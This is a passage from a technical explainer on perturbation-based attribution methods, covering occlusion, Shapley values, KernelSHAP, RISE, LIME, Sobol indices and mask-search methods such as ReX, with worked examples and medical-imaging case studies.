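The gradient with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ, and multiplying it by the input gives wᵢxᵢ again. A patch removes several terms at once, so its score is the sum of its pixels' scores. With any other replacement value bᵢ, the occlusion score becomes wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), and the gradient must be multiplied by xᵢ − bᵢ to match. Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every photograph, so a zero in their network's input stood for an average pixel rather than a black one.

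For a nonlinear model, occlusion and gradient times input can disagree even about a single feature. Occlusion uses the average gradient between zero and the feature's value, whereas gradient times input uses the gradient at that value. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, setting x to zero lowers the output by 9. The gradient at 3 is 6, so gradient times input gives 18, twice the actual change.

Occlusion and gradient times input can also agree about each feature but disagree about a group. Take f(x) = x₁x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, where the output is 6. Removing either feature lowers the output to zero, so each has an occlusion score of 6, and gradient times input also gives 6 for each. But a patch that covers both features lowers the output by only 6, while their gradient times input scores add up to 12. Because the effect of a patch is not the sum of the effects of its parts, patch size changes how much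 importance the map assigns, whereas for a linear model it changes only how blurred the map is. Ancona and colleagues prove that the scores of occlusion, gradient times input and three related methods add up correctly for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly.

How much the methods differ depends on the network. Ancona and colleagues tested a very shallow network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It behaved almost linearly, and all the methods gave equivalent results. For Inception V3, a much more complex image classifier, the gradient-based methods often failed to predict whether a region raised or lowered the output, and their heatmaps were noisy. Occlusion is worth the extra computation for networks like this, at least when the aim is to find the few most important features.

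### Use on medical scans

Doctors need to know whether a model that detects a tumour is responding to the tumour itself, and medical researchers often use occlusion maps to check. For three-dimensional scans, the patch becomes a block. In *ORGANIC-3D*, Liu, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined models that score how well a CT scan matches a sentence such as "There is a mass in the right kidney". They moved a 24-millimetre-wide block of normal tissue in 16-millimetre steps across the slice that contained the lesion, and recorded how far the match score fell.

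Radiologists had marked the lesions, so Liu and colleagues could compare each map with the lesion's marked location. For their own model, the important region was inside the lesion or on its edge, except for one diffuse lung condition, where it spread over the affected lung. Publicly available models often depended on regions outside the lesion. One model's score for a nodule in the right lung depended on the middle of the chest, and another's score for a pancreatic tumour depended on the liver. A third model correctly detected a tumour in the right kidney, but its map highlighted the left kidney.

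These maps cover only nine findings, and Liu and colleagues scaled each map to its own maximum, so the brightest spot looks the same whether a model reacts strongly or hardly at all. A separate test better shows how general the result is. They replaced each marked lesion with normal tissue and checked whether the score fell more than after the same edit to a healthy part of the same organ. For chest lesions, the score fell more in 75% of cases for their model and in 51% to 70% for the public models. A model that ignored the lesions would reach about 50%. The maps don't show that their model fails this test for a quarter of the chest lesions.

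Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies*, applied occlusion to MRI scans of whole brains. Their network predicts from a scan whether a person has each of six kinds of brain damage, and autopsies supplied the true answers. They set cubes of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels (the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels) to zero, one cube at a time, and averaged the resulting maps from 100 people. About 32,000 cubes fit into each scan without overlapping, so the 100 maps would take more than three million runs for each kind of damage.

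The results were hard to interpret. Occlusion and the five other explanation methods that Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried mostly disagreed on which regions mattered. Several maps had strong signals in unexpected places such as the brain stem, and many highlighted one side of the brain much more than the other, although none of these diseases tends to favour one side. The researchers don't know why. They suggest that when a cube hides a feature on one side, its counterpart on the other side is still visible, so the maps may pick out asymmetries between the two.

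Every method's map showed the one-sidedness for Lewy bodies, the protein clumps found in Parkinson's disease and some dementias. The network's accuracy suggests another reason for caution about these maps. Its balanced accuracy for Lewy bodies was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. A map of such a network may correctly show what the network responds to, but what it responds to has little to do with the disease.

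Occlusion also works for models that predict a number instead of a class. *Predicting categorical and continuous Alzheimer's disease outcomes from a single MRI scan* (2026) masks parts of the brain and maps how much the error of a predicted cognitive score rises when each part is hidden. The increases are averaged over all patients with Alzheimer's disease, so the map is a global explanation of which parts of the brain the model's accuracy depends on.

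A single block hides only adjacent tissue. This suits a tumour, which is in one place, but Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) point out in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* that many brain disorders involve disrupted connections between distant regions. To test whether a model relies on such a connection, an analyst would have to hide both ends at once. With 32,000 cubes, there are about 500 million pairs, far too many to try.

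The computation required is an even greater obstacle in pathology, where a scanned tissue slide can contain billions of pixels. A slide measuring 50,000 pixels on each side would need about 50,000 queries with a 224-pixel patch and no overlap. Innani and colleagues consider occlusion feasible only for selected parts of a slide. They also warn that a plain black or coloured square doesn't resemble real tissue and can distort the scores. They recommend blurring the region or filling it in from neighbouring tissue.

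Innani and colleagues recommend occlusion for checking other explanations. If a faster method highlights part of a slide, hiding that part shows whether the prediction depends on it. They advise researchers to report at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based explanation and to describe where the explanations differ. But they class occlusion as a research tool for validating models and say that nobody has yet validated it for clinical use.

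## How are features scored when they act together?

Occlusion maps and other leave-one-out scores measure what one feature adds when all the others are present, which can hide features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) illustrate this in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* by asking what (1 OR 1) equals in Boolean logic. The answer is 1, and it stays 1 if we cover either value, because the other is enough. Both values therefore have a leave-one-out score of 0, which wrongly suggests that neither contributed to the answer.

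Suppose that a covered value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With both values covered, OR gives 1 in three cases out of four, so the expected output is 3/4. The two values in (1 OR 1) together raise it by 1/4, yet both leave-one-out scores are 0. For (1 AND 1), the scores sum to 1, which is more than the actual rise of 3/4.

| Values kept | Expected output, OR | Expected output, AND |
|---|---|---|
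| Neither | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| One of the two | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Covering either value in (1 AND 1) lowers the output from 1 to 1/2, so each scores 1/2. The scores add up to 1, but covering both values lowers the output by only 3/4. Leave-one-out scores are too low for features that can replace each other and too high for features that need each other.

### Shapley values

A fairer score would measure a feature's effect alongside every possible set of other features. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a formula for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat the features as players and the rise in the model's output as the winnings. The Shapley value of feature i is

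φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight has a simple meaning. Imagine revealing the features one at a time in a random order. There are d! orders, and the weight is the share of them in which exactly the features in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output at the moment when i appears.

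Two features can be added in only two orders. In (1 OR 1), a feature adds 1/4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each feature's Shapley value is the average, 1/8. Together they account for the full rise of 1/4. In (1 AND 1), a feature adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so each gets 3/8, and together they account for the full rise of 3/4.

Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

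- Efficiency: the scores add up to the gap between the output with all features and the output with none.
- Symmetry: two features that have the same effect on every set they could join get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output scores 0.
- Additivity: if one model's output is the sum of two others', each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two models.

Leave-one-out scores satisfy every axiom except efficiency. Additivity is the hardest axiom to defend for explanations, because someone who wants to understand one model may not care how its scores would combine with another's. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive the same formula from a more natural condition called consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes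 at least as much as before to every set.

The Shapley axioms don't specify how to replace the values of removed features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat all possible values as equally likely, while Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the distribution of the removed features conditional on the features that are kept. The two methods can therefore give different Shapley values for the same prediction.

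### Sampling the orders

With 30 features there are more than a billion sets S, and most fill-in rules need many runs of the model for each set. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid both costs by sampling orders and replacement values at the same time. To estimate the score of feature i for input x:

1. Pick a random order of the features and a random input y.
2. Build an input with x's values for the features that come before i in the order, and y's values for i and everything after it.
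3. Make a copy in which feature i has x's value instead.
4. Run the model on both and subtract the first output from the second.
5. Repeat m times and average the differences.

The estimate is correct on average, and its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, m, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, each difference lies between −1 and 1. In the worst case, bringing 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true values takes about 65,000 samples per feature, with two queries per sample.

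Real models usually need far fewer samples. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's tests, about a thousand samples per feature gave reasonably small errors. The number depended on how much the model had learned, since a model that hardly responds to its inputs produces differences close to zero. The hardest case was a neural network trained on Monks2, a puzzle with six features. By their formula, its explanation needs a little over 100,000 samples. The puzzle has only 432 possible inputs, so running the network on all of them would have given exact scores with much less computation. Sampling is worthwhile when there are too many possible inputs to run. On a heart-disease dataset with 279 features, each explanation took more than an hour for one of the classifiers.

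### KernelSHAP

Sampling orders makes poor use of each query. Even if the analyst reveals the features one after another and records every output along the way, each output helps to estimate at most two scores, as *PolySHAP* (2026) points out: that of the feature just added and that of the next one. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP uses every query for every score. It fits a simple additive model to the outputs,

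u(S) = β₀ + (sum of βᵢ over the features i in S)

and chooses the coefficients to minimise the weighted squared error, Σ_S w(S) [u(S) − v(S)]². The weight of a set with k features is

w(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. For the empty set and the full set, the weight is infinite, so the fit must match those two outputs exactly. This fixes β₀ at v(∅), the output with no features, and makes the coefficients add up to v(D) − v(∅).

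For (1 OR 1), β₀ is 3/4 and β₁ + β₂ must be 1/4. The two remaining sets each contain a single value and have equal weights, so we minimise (β₁ − 1/4)² + (β₂ − 1/4)². Under the constraint, this sum is smallest when both coefficients are 1/8, which are the Shapley values.

The same holds for any number of features. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write out the solution of the regression, and it simplifies to

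βᵢ = [v(D) − v(∅)] / d + (bᵢ − b̄) / (½ − a)

Here all averages run over the remaining sets, weighted by w. The quantity bᵢ is the average of v(S), counting the output as zero whenever S leaves out i; b̄ is the mean of the bᵢ over all features; and a is the weighted share of sets that contain both of two given features. The first term splits the total gap equally. The second moves credit towards features whose presence goes with high outputs. If we insert the weights and collect the terms, the output of a set with k features enters βᵢ with weight

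- +1 / [k · C(d, k)] if the set contains i,
- −1 / [(d − k) · C(d, k)] if it doesn't.

Shapley's formula gives each output exactly these weights.

The equivalence is exact only if the regression includes all 2^d sets, as *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) stresses. In practice, KernelSHAP samples masks with probabilities proportional to w and fits the regression to them. The weights are much larger for masks that keep very few or very many features. With ten features, the weight is 0.1 for a mask that keeps one and 0.0014 for a mask that keeps five.

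*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier presentation of the idea, compared regression with sampled orders on two decision trees, one using ten features and one using only 3 of 100. Regression was much more accurate on both. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) explains that this is because all the sampled outputs help to estimate each score.

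### RISE

Photographs have too many pixels for a regression with one coefficient per pixel. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) uses a simpler score for each pixel, the model's average output over random masks that leave it visible. The procedure for a photograph 224 pixels wide is as follows.

1. Draw a grid of 7 × 7 cells and set each cell to 1 (visible) or 0 (hidden) with equal probability.
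2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which turns the sharp borders between cells into gradual transitions.
3. Cut out a 224 × 224 window at a random position, so that the cells don't always fall in the same places.
4. Multiply the photograph by the mask. Pixels where the mask is 0 turn black, and pixels at intermediate values are dimmed.
5. Run the model and record the score of the class.
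6. After N masks, compute each pixel's importance as

importance(pixel) = Σⱼ f(image under mask j) · Mⱼ(pixel) / (N · ½)

where Mⱼ(pixel) is the value of mask j at that pixel and ½ is its average value.

The coarse grid allows far fewer patterns than there would be if every pixel could vary independently. It also avoids scattered single-pixel changes, which can alter a classifier's output for reasons that have little to do with what the picture shows. Enlarging the grid smoothly avoids adding hard edges to the masked images.

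Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50. In one photograph of several sheep, ResNet50 also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and the researchers suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

They also show maps with a lot of background noise and attribute it partly to the limited number of masks. The formula adds noise too, because some pixels are by chance visible in more masks than others. Even if a model's output never changed, the map would be slightly blotchy. Dividing by each pixel's actual visibility, instead of the expected ½, would remove this part of the noise.

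Innani and colleagues describe a variant for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The variant samples subsets of patches instead of subsets of pixels.

### LIME

LIME fits an additive model, as KernelSHAP does, but uses different weights and limits the number of features. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to show that the husky classifier relied on snow.

1. Divide the image into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar colour.
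2. Pick a random number of patches to keep, pick that many at random, and grey out the rest.
3. Run the model on the result, and repeat for N masks.
4. Give each masked image a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Choose K patches with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero.
6. Fit an ordinary weighted regression to those K patches and report its coefficients.

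The limit K keeps the explanation short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 for the image classifier Inception, and each explanation took about ten minutes. Explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took less than three seconds on a laptop with 5,000 samples.

For text, words take the place of image patches. One classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

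A linear fit can't be faithful if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input. The analyst can check for this by measuring how well the linear fit predicts the model's outputs on the masked copies.

### The same queries with different weights

All of these methods run the model on masked copies of one input and combine the outputs. A made-up example shows how much the way they are combined matters. A photograph has four patches: a dog's left eye, its right eye, its collar and some background. The "dog" score is 0.6 if at least one eye is visible, plus 0.2 if the collar is visible. Assume we query all 16 masks, so there is no sampling error.

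| Method | How the outputs enter a patch's score | Each eye | Collar | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Full image minus the image without the patch | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| LIME, no limit on patches | Additive fit, weights falling by two thirds per hidden patch | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Shapley value, KernelSHAP | Additive fit, high weights for nearly full and nearly empty masks | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
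| Patch alone | Only the patch visible minus the empty image | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| RISE | Average output when the patch is visible | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The collar acts independently of everything else, so the four methods that measure a change all give it 0.2. The eyes can replace each other, and their scores range from 0 to 0.6. LIME ranks the collar above each eye, but the Shapley value ranks it below them.

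LIME's result depends on σ. If D is the straight-line distance between masks written as lists of 0s and 1s, D² equals the number of hidden patches, and each additional hidden patch multiplies the weight by a fixed factor set by σ. The table uses a factor of one third. As the factor approaches zero, only masks that hide almost nothing count, and the scores approach the leave-one-out scores. With a factor of 1, all masks count equally, and each eye scores 0.3, the same as its Shapley value in this example. Changing σ therefore changes how much credit redundant features get, perhaps without the user knowing it. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's weights as a heuristic choice that can violate consistency or fail to account for the whole output.

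RISE's scores are on a different scale. The background scores 0.55 because the model's average output is 0.55 whether or not the background is visible, so only differences between scores within a RISE map are meaningful.

Covert and colleagues show that LIME's weighted fit includes several other attribution methods as special cases. Sarpong and Commey list the distribution of perturbations among the choices that define a score. The example supports them, because the ranking changes between rows even though the replacement value and the queries stay the same. None of the rows is wrong; leave-one-out, for example, correctly shows that losing one eye wouldn't matter, which is useful for testing whether the classifier tolerates a partly hidden face. Shapley values are better for finding out what the prediction depends on.

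### Variance-based scores

Engineers and physicists have long used another way to score inputs that act together. They vary all the inputs of a simulation at random and work out how much of the variance of the output comes from each one. The shares are called Sobol indices. If X₁, …, X_d are independent random inputs, two indices describe input i:

- The first-order index is Var(E[f | Xᵢ]) / Var(f), the share of the variance that i explains by itself.
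- The total index is E[Var(f | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(f), the share that remains, on average, when every other input is fixed. It includes all the interactions in which i takes part.

The total index is never smaller than the first-order index, and the difference between them measures interaction. In the dog example, with each patch visible half the time, an eye has a first-order index of 0.29 and a total index of 0.58, so half of its influence depends on whether the other eye is visible. The collar's indices are both 0.13, so it does not interact with the other patches.

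Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, applied these indices to images. They divided each image into 11 × 11 regions and gave each region a random visibility between 0 (fully hidden) and 1 (intact). They draw two sets of N random masks, A and B, and for each region i they make a copy of A in which only region i takes its values from B. The total index of region i is half the average squared difference between the model's outputs for A and for the copy, divided by the variance of the outputs. This method changes one region at a time, as occlusion does, but against many random backgrounds instead of only the intact image.

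The method takes N(d + 2) queries. With N = 32 and d = 121 regions, that is 3,936 queries, about half of what RISE uses for ResNet50. On the same hardware, it took 6.4 seconds per image and RISE took 13.2. In a picture of a lynx, comparing the two indices showed that the tips of the ears mattered only when an eye was also visible.

Squaring the differences removes their sign, so a total index doesn't show whether a region raised or lowered the class score. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a version that adds a sign, taken from an ordinary occlusion of each region. The signed version did better at pointing to the right object in most of their tests on photographs containing several objects, where hiding the wrong object can cause most of the variance.

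Using many masks does not always improve the scores. Fel and colleagues tested methods on film reviews classified by the language model BERT, measuring how far the model's score fell when the words each method ranked as most important were deleted. By this measure, leaving out one word at a time identified the decisive words better than Sobol indices did. They attribute this to their masks, which removed half of the words on average, often including words critical to the prediction. When they removed far fewer words per mask, the difference disappeared.

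### How much the scores change from run to run

Methods that sample masks at random give slightly different scores each time. Fel and colleagues used 500 images to measure how quickly the scores stabilize, with 7 × 7 grids for both methods. They calculated the rank correlation between each method's ranking of regions after a given number of queries and its ranking after 10,000. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical.

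| Queries | RISE | Total Sobol index |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| 7,000 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

After 7,000 queries, close to the recommended number, RISE's ranking still differed noticeably from its later result. Some of this difference is harmless, because many regions in a photograph hardly matter and their order is almost arbitrary. The test measures only stability, and a method could settle quickly on misleading scores. Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE's average benchmark results barely changed over three runs, but averages over many images can stay constant while individual maps change.

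KernelSHAP has the same problem. Covert and Lee explained one prediction from a census dataset 250 times and compared the results with the true Shapley values. Very little of the error was consistent bias. Almost all of it was random variation between runs, which can be estimated and reduced.

Their first remedy is a stopping rule. While KernelSHAP runs, it also computes several independent estimates from smaller batches of masks, and the spread of those estimates gives a standard deviation for each score. The analyst stops when the largest standard deviation falls below, say, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Since the variance is inversely proportional to the number of queries, the analyst can also forecast how many queries this will take. If the standard deviation is 5% of the gap after 1,000 queries, reaching 1% will take about 25,000 in total. The standard deviations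 also provide confidence intervals, which the original KernelSHAP lacked.

They also recommend paired sampling, in which the analyst runs the model on each sampled mask and on its complement, which swaps the hidden and kept features. On four datasets, the original KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many queries as the paired version to reach the same error, and about 9 times as many on average.

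Drawing the same mask repeatedly is also wasteful. With ten features, KernelSHAP would draw each mask that keeps a single feature about ten times in 500 draws. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, the repeats add no information. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) removes them. Its scores were about as accurate as those from an improved version of KernelSHAP in the software package shapr. The main benefit is that formulas from survey statistics can then estimate the uncertainty of each score, and this estimate correctly falls to zero once every mask has been queried.

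### Estimators that need fewer queries

For years, pairing worked much better than researchers could explain. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that it improves KernelSHAP's estimates. PolySHAP, which adds terms for combinations of features to the regression, helps explain why. Ordinary KernelSHAP with pairing is equivalent to a regression that includes a term for every pair of features, so it handles two-way interactions without extra coefficients.

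Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) found the general reason in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, and it can be seen in the weights above. A set of k features that contains i has weight +1/[k · C(d, k)]. Its complement has d − k features and leaves out i, so its weight is −1/[k · C(d, k)]. Only the difference between the two outputs therefore affects the Shapley value, and anything they have in common cancels. If the analyst queries only one of the two sets, the common part stays in the data as noise.

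Their estimator, OddSHAP, fits only this difference. It first trains decision trees on the sampled outputs to find the most important combinations of features, then runs a regression on only those combinations. Fumagalli and colleagues compared it with ten other estimators on eight tasks, using about 100 queries per feature. The table gives the average squared error for three of the tasks, which involve a language model, a health survey and crime statistics. LeverageSHAP is a version of KernelSHAP that samples masks according to their influence on the regression, and RegressionMSR fits decision trees, then corrects their remaining error.

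| Estimator | DistilBERT, 14 features | NHANES, 79 features | Crime, 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled orders | 0.00062 | 0.0035 | 2.7 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.000077 | 0.00062 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.000031 | 0.00024 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.000058 | 0.13 |

The scales differ between columns because the models' outputs have different scales. On the health survey, OddSHAP's error was about 1/60 of the error from sampled orders for the same number of queries. OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight tasks, but RegressionMSR beat it on DistilBERT and on an image classifier with 16 features.

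All the estimators in this table choose masks by rules that treat every feature alike. An adaptive method uses the outputs from earlier masks to choose the next one. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outputs of untried masks and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then queries the pair of masks expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier adaptive method, ShaplEIG, needed few queries but could take hours or even days to choose them. ShapleyOG cut this overhead by a factor of up to 1,634 with the same accuracy, partly by modelling only the difference between the outputs of complementary masks.

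Whether choosing queries adaptively helps depends on how slow the model is. Rundel and colleagues found that ShapleyOG beat the non-adaptive estimators for the same total computing time when each query took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand queries were enough. A large neural network can be that slow. A small model of tabular data processes thousands of queries in the time it takes to choose one carefully, so simple paired sampling works better there.

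### Interactions behind a single score

Even exact Shapley values can be the same for models that behave very differently. Suppose one model outputs 1 when its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, differ and 0 otherwise, while another outputs the average of x₁ and 1 − x₂. Both output 1 for the input (1, 0). If a hidden value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, each model's expected output is 1/2 with both values hidden. Revealing either value leaves the first model's expected output at 1/2 and raises the second's to 3/4, and revealing both raises each model's to 1. Each input therefore has a Shapley value of 1/4 in both models. But if both inputs flip, to (0, 1), the first model still outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

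Štrumbelj and Kononenko's definition of an interaction separates the two models:

I(1, 2) = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

The interaction effect is 1/2 for the first model, 0 for the second, −1/4 for (1 OR 1), and +1/4 for (1 AND 1). The Shapley value adds half of this effect to each feature's individual effect, so a reader can't tell from the scores how much came from the interaction.

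The effects of an interaction can also cancel out. Suppose that revealing one feature raises the output by 0.2 if another is still hidden and lowers it by 0.2 if the other is visible. The first feature's Shapley value is then 0. A score of 0 therefore doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant, even though the dummy axiom guarantees that irrelevant features score 0. The total Sobol index would be above zero here, but it wouldn't identify the other feature involved.

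Reporting every interaction soon becomes impractical. An image with 121 regions has 7,260 pairs and far more groups of three or more, so methods for long prompts have to search for the few interactions that matter. A first step that needs less computation is to check how well the additive model fits the outputs that KernelSHAP or LIME has already collected. For (1 OR 1), KernelSHAP's fitted model predicts 7/8 when one value is visible, while the true output is 1. The error of 1/8 is as large as the scores, which clearly indicates that the two values should be explained together.

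## How can one find the smallest region that decides a prediction?

Separate scores for each feature don't show which features decide a prediction together. An analyst can instead search for a single region that decides it. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) defines two kinds of such region. The smallest destroying region is the smallest part of an image whose removal prevents a confident classification. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part that allows a confident classification by itself.

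The two can differ even in the simplest logical cases. Suppose we replace hidden values with 0.

| Expression | Smallest sufficient set | Smallest destroying set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 OR 1 | Either value | Both values |
| 1 AND 1 | Both values | Either value |

Photographs often contain redundant evidence, so they behave more like OR. In Dabkowski and Gal's picture of seals, the smallest sufficient region shows parts of one seal's face, including its whiskers. The classifier labels this fragment a seal with over 90% confidence, though a person would find it hard to recognise. The destroying region is much larger because it has to cover all the evidence for seals.

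Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, call a region complete if it is a minimal region that is both sufficient and destroying. In both rows of the table, only the two values together are complete. They also prove that every sufficient region overlaps every destroying region if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that revealing more of the image never undoes the original classification. If the two didn't overlap, removing the destroying region would leave the sufficient one visible, so the classification would not change.

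Real image classifiers aren't monotonic, so an analyst can't assume that a region that gets a certain label on its own will keep that label when more pixels are added. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, the network ResNet50 labels a small set of pixels from a photograph "ladybug". With a handful more pixels, it changes the label to "eft", a young newt, but it labels the whole photograph "ladybug".

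There are too many regions to try them all. Kelly and Chockler prove that the exact problem is co-NP-complete, which means no known method for solving it stays fast as the input grows. All the methods below are approximations.

### Optimising a mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turn the search into an optimisation problem. Their mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel intact and 0 blurs it heavily. Because the values vary continuously, the analyst can start with a rough mask and improve it in small steps by following the gradient. To find a destroying region, the analyst minimises

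λ₁ · Σ(1 − m) + f_c(x under m)

where f_c is the probability of the class and λ₁ is the price of deleting a pixel. Fong and Vedaldi call this the deletion game. In the preservation game, which looks for a sufficient region, the analyst minimises λ₁ · Σm − f_c(x under m).

Without further restrictions, the optimiser finds masks that fool the network. For a photograph of a cup, it produced a mask with intricate swirls along the rim. For another, it added sharp patterns to the sky instead of deleting a pole. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that barely changes a picture of a tabby cat but stops the classifier from recognising the cat.

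These masks solve the stated problem, because they lower the score and delete very little, but they don't show which part of the photograph made the network recognise a cat. A mask for a 224×224-pixel photograph has about 50,000 adjustable values, enough to create an adversarial example, which is an input deliberately altered to make a model err.

Fong and Vedaldi therefore restrict the mask. As in RISE, they enlarge a coarse grid smoothly, here one of 28 × 28 cells. They add a penalty for differences between neighbouring values. They also shift the image by a few pixels at random at each step, so that a pattern which works only in one exact position gains little. The full objective is

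λ₁ · Σ(1 − m) + λ₂ · Σ|∇m|^β + E[f_c(shifted x under m)]

where ∇m is the change in m from one pixel to the next and E is the average over random shifts. They used λ₁ = 0.0001, λ₂ = 0.01, β = 3 and 300 steps.

The resulting masks are easy to check by editing the photograph. In a picture of a truck, a gradient-based method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box based on the optimised mask lowered the probability significantly. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and blurring each separately confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that the training pictures of chocolate sauce contained more spoons than jars.

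### Fixing the area

The mask still depends on the penalties, and neither the image nor the model determines how large they should be. Suppose that blurring 5% of a photograph lowers the class probability to 0.3 and blurring 20% lowers it to 0.1. If the penalty is λ times the fraction of the image blurred, the totals to minimize are 0.05λ + 0.3 and 0.2λ + 0.1. The larger region has the lower total if λ is below 4/3, and the smaller region does if λ is above 4/3.

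Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, remove this choice by fixing the area in advance:

1. Choose an area, such as 5% of the image.
2. Among smooth masks that keep this area, find the one with the highest class score.
3. Repeat for 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.
4. Report the smallest area whose score reaches a chosen threshold, such as the score of the intact image.

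To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask's values from lowest to highest and penalises any difference from the ideal list, which for a 5% area is 95% zeros followed by 5% ones. The penalty's weight only needs to be large, because the penalty enforces a limit and doesn't trade area against score. Smoothness needs no penalty because the way the mask is built guarantees it.

In a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the whole image. Fong and colleagues also found that the score rose steadily with the area, up to the area they report, for 98.45% of the images. This result can be reconciled with the ladybug example. The test is easy to pass, because there are no two smaller areas to compare if the reported area is 5% or 10%. Their masks are also smooth regions chosen for high scores, whereas adding a few pixels changed the ladybug's label.

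They also state that no smaller mask reaches the threshold. This is true by definition if step 2 finds the best mask, but gradient search can stop at a mask that is only better than similar ones. The claim also applies only to smooth masks and, in practice, to the six areas tested.

Both methods need the model's gradients, so neither is strictly black-box, despite the title of the 2017 paper. Fong and Vedaldi's mask has 784 cells, so estimating the gradients from queries would take 785 model runs per step, or about 235,000 per image.

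### Predicting the mask in one pass

Optimising a new mask for every image is slow, so Dabkowski and Gal train a second network to produce the mask directly. The training objective asks for a region that is both sufficient and destroying:

λ₁ · roughness + λ₂ · area − log f_c(region alone) + λ₃ · f_c(image without region)^λ₄

They trained the network on 250,000 photographs. It receives an image and the name of a class, but at first it masked the main object whatever the class. They fixed this by naming a wrong class 30% of the time and penalising any mask in those cases. They also varied the replacement at random between a blur and a noisy colour, so that the network couldn't adapt its masks to one kind of replacement. Training requires gradients from the classifier, but the trained network makes more than 100 masks per second without access to the classifier.

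Dabkowski and Gal checked how well a box drawn around the mask located the object. For the classifier GoogLeNet, the box was wrong for 36.9% of images, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks and 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre. This measures whether the mask finds the object, which is not always what the classifier used. A mask network that has learned what dogs look like might outline a husky even if the classifier relied on the snow. The objective discourages this, but only on average over the training images. To check the mask for a particular image, it is enough to query the classifier twice, once with only the region visible and once with only the region hidden.

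### ReX

ReX is a search tool that uses only queries. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, base it on the theory of actual causality, which defines when one particular event caused another. They define an explanation as a set of pixels that meets two conditions:

- With only these pixels visible and the rest masked, the classifier's first choice is the same as for the full image.
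- No smaller set contained in it has this property.

An explanation in this sense is minimal but not necessarily the smallest possible, and an image can have several. One photograph shows a bus with a person standing in front of the middle. The rear tyre is enough to get the label "bus", and so is the front tyre together with a tiny piece of the rear one.

ReX finds an approximate explanation as follows.

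1. Cut the image into four rectangles at random and query the model with every combination of them visible.
2. Give each rectangle a score called its responsibility. As *You Only Explain Once* (2023) explains, a rectangle that is sufficient alone scores 1, and one that belongs to a smallest sufficient set of n rectangles scores 1/n. A rectangle with no influence scores 0, and ReX stops examining it.
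3. Cut the remaining rectangles into four again and repeat, keeping any others they depend on visible, until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels.
4. Repeat the whole process with other random cuts, typically 20 in all, and average the results.
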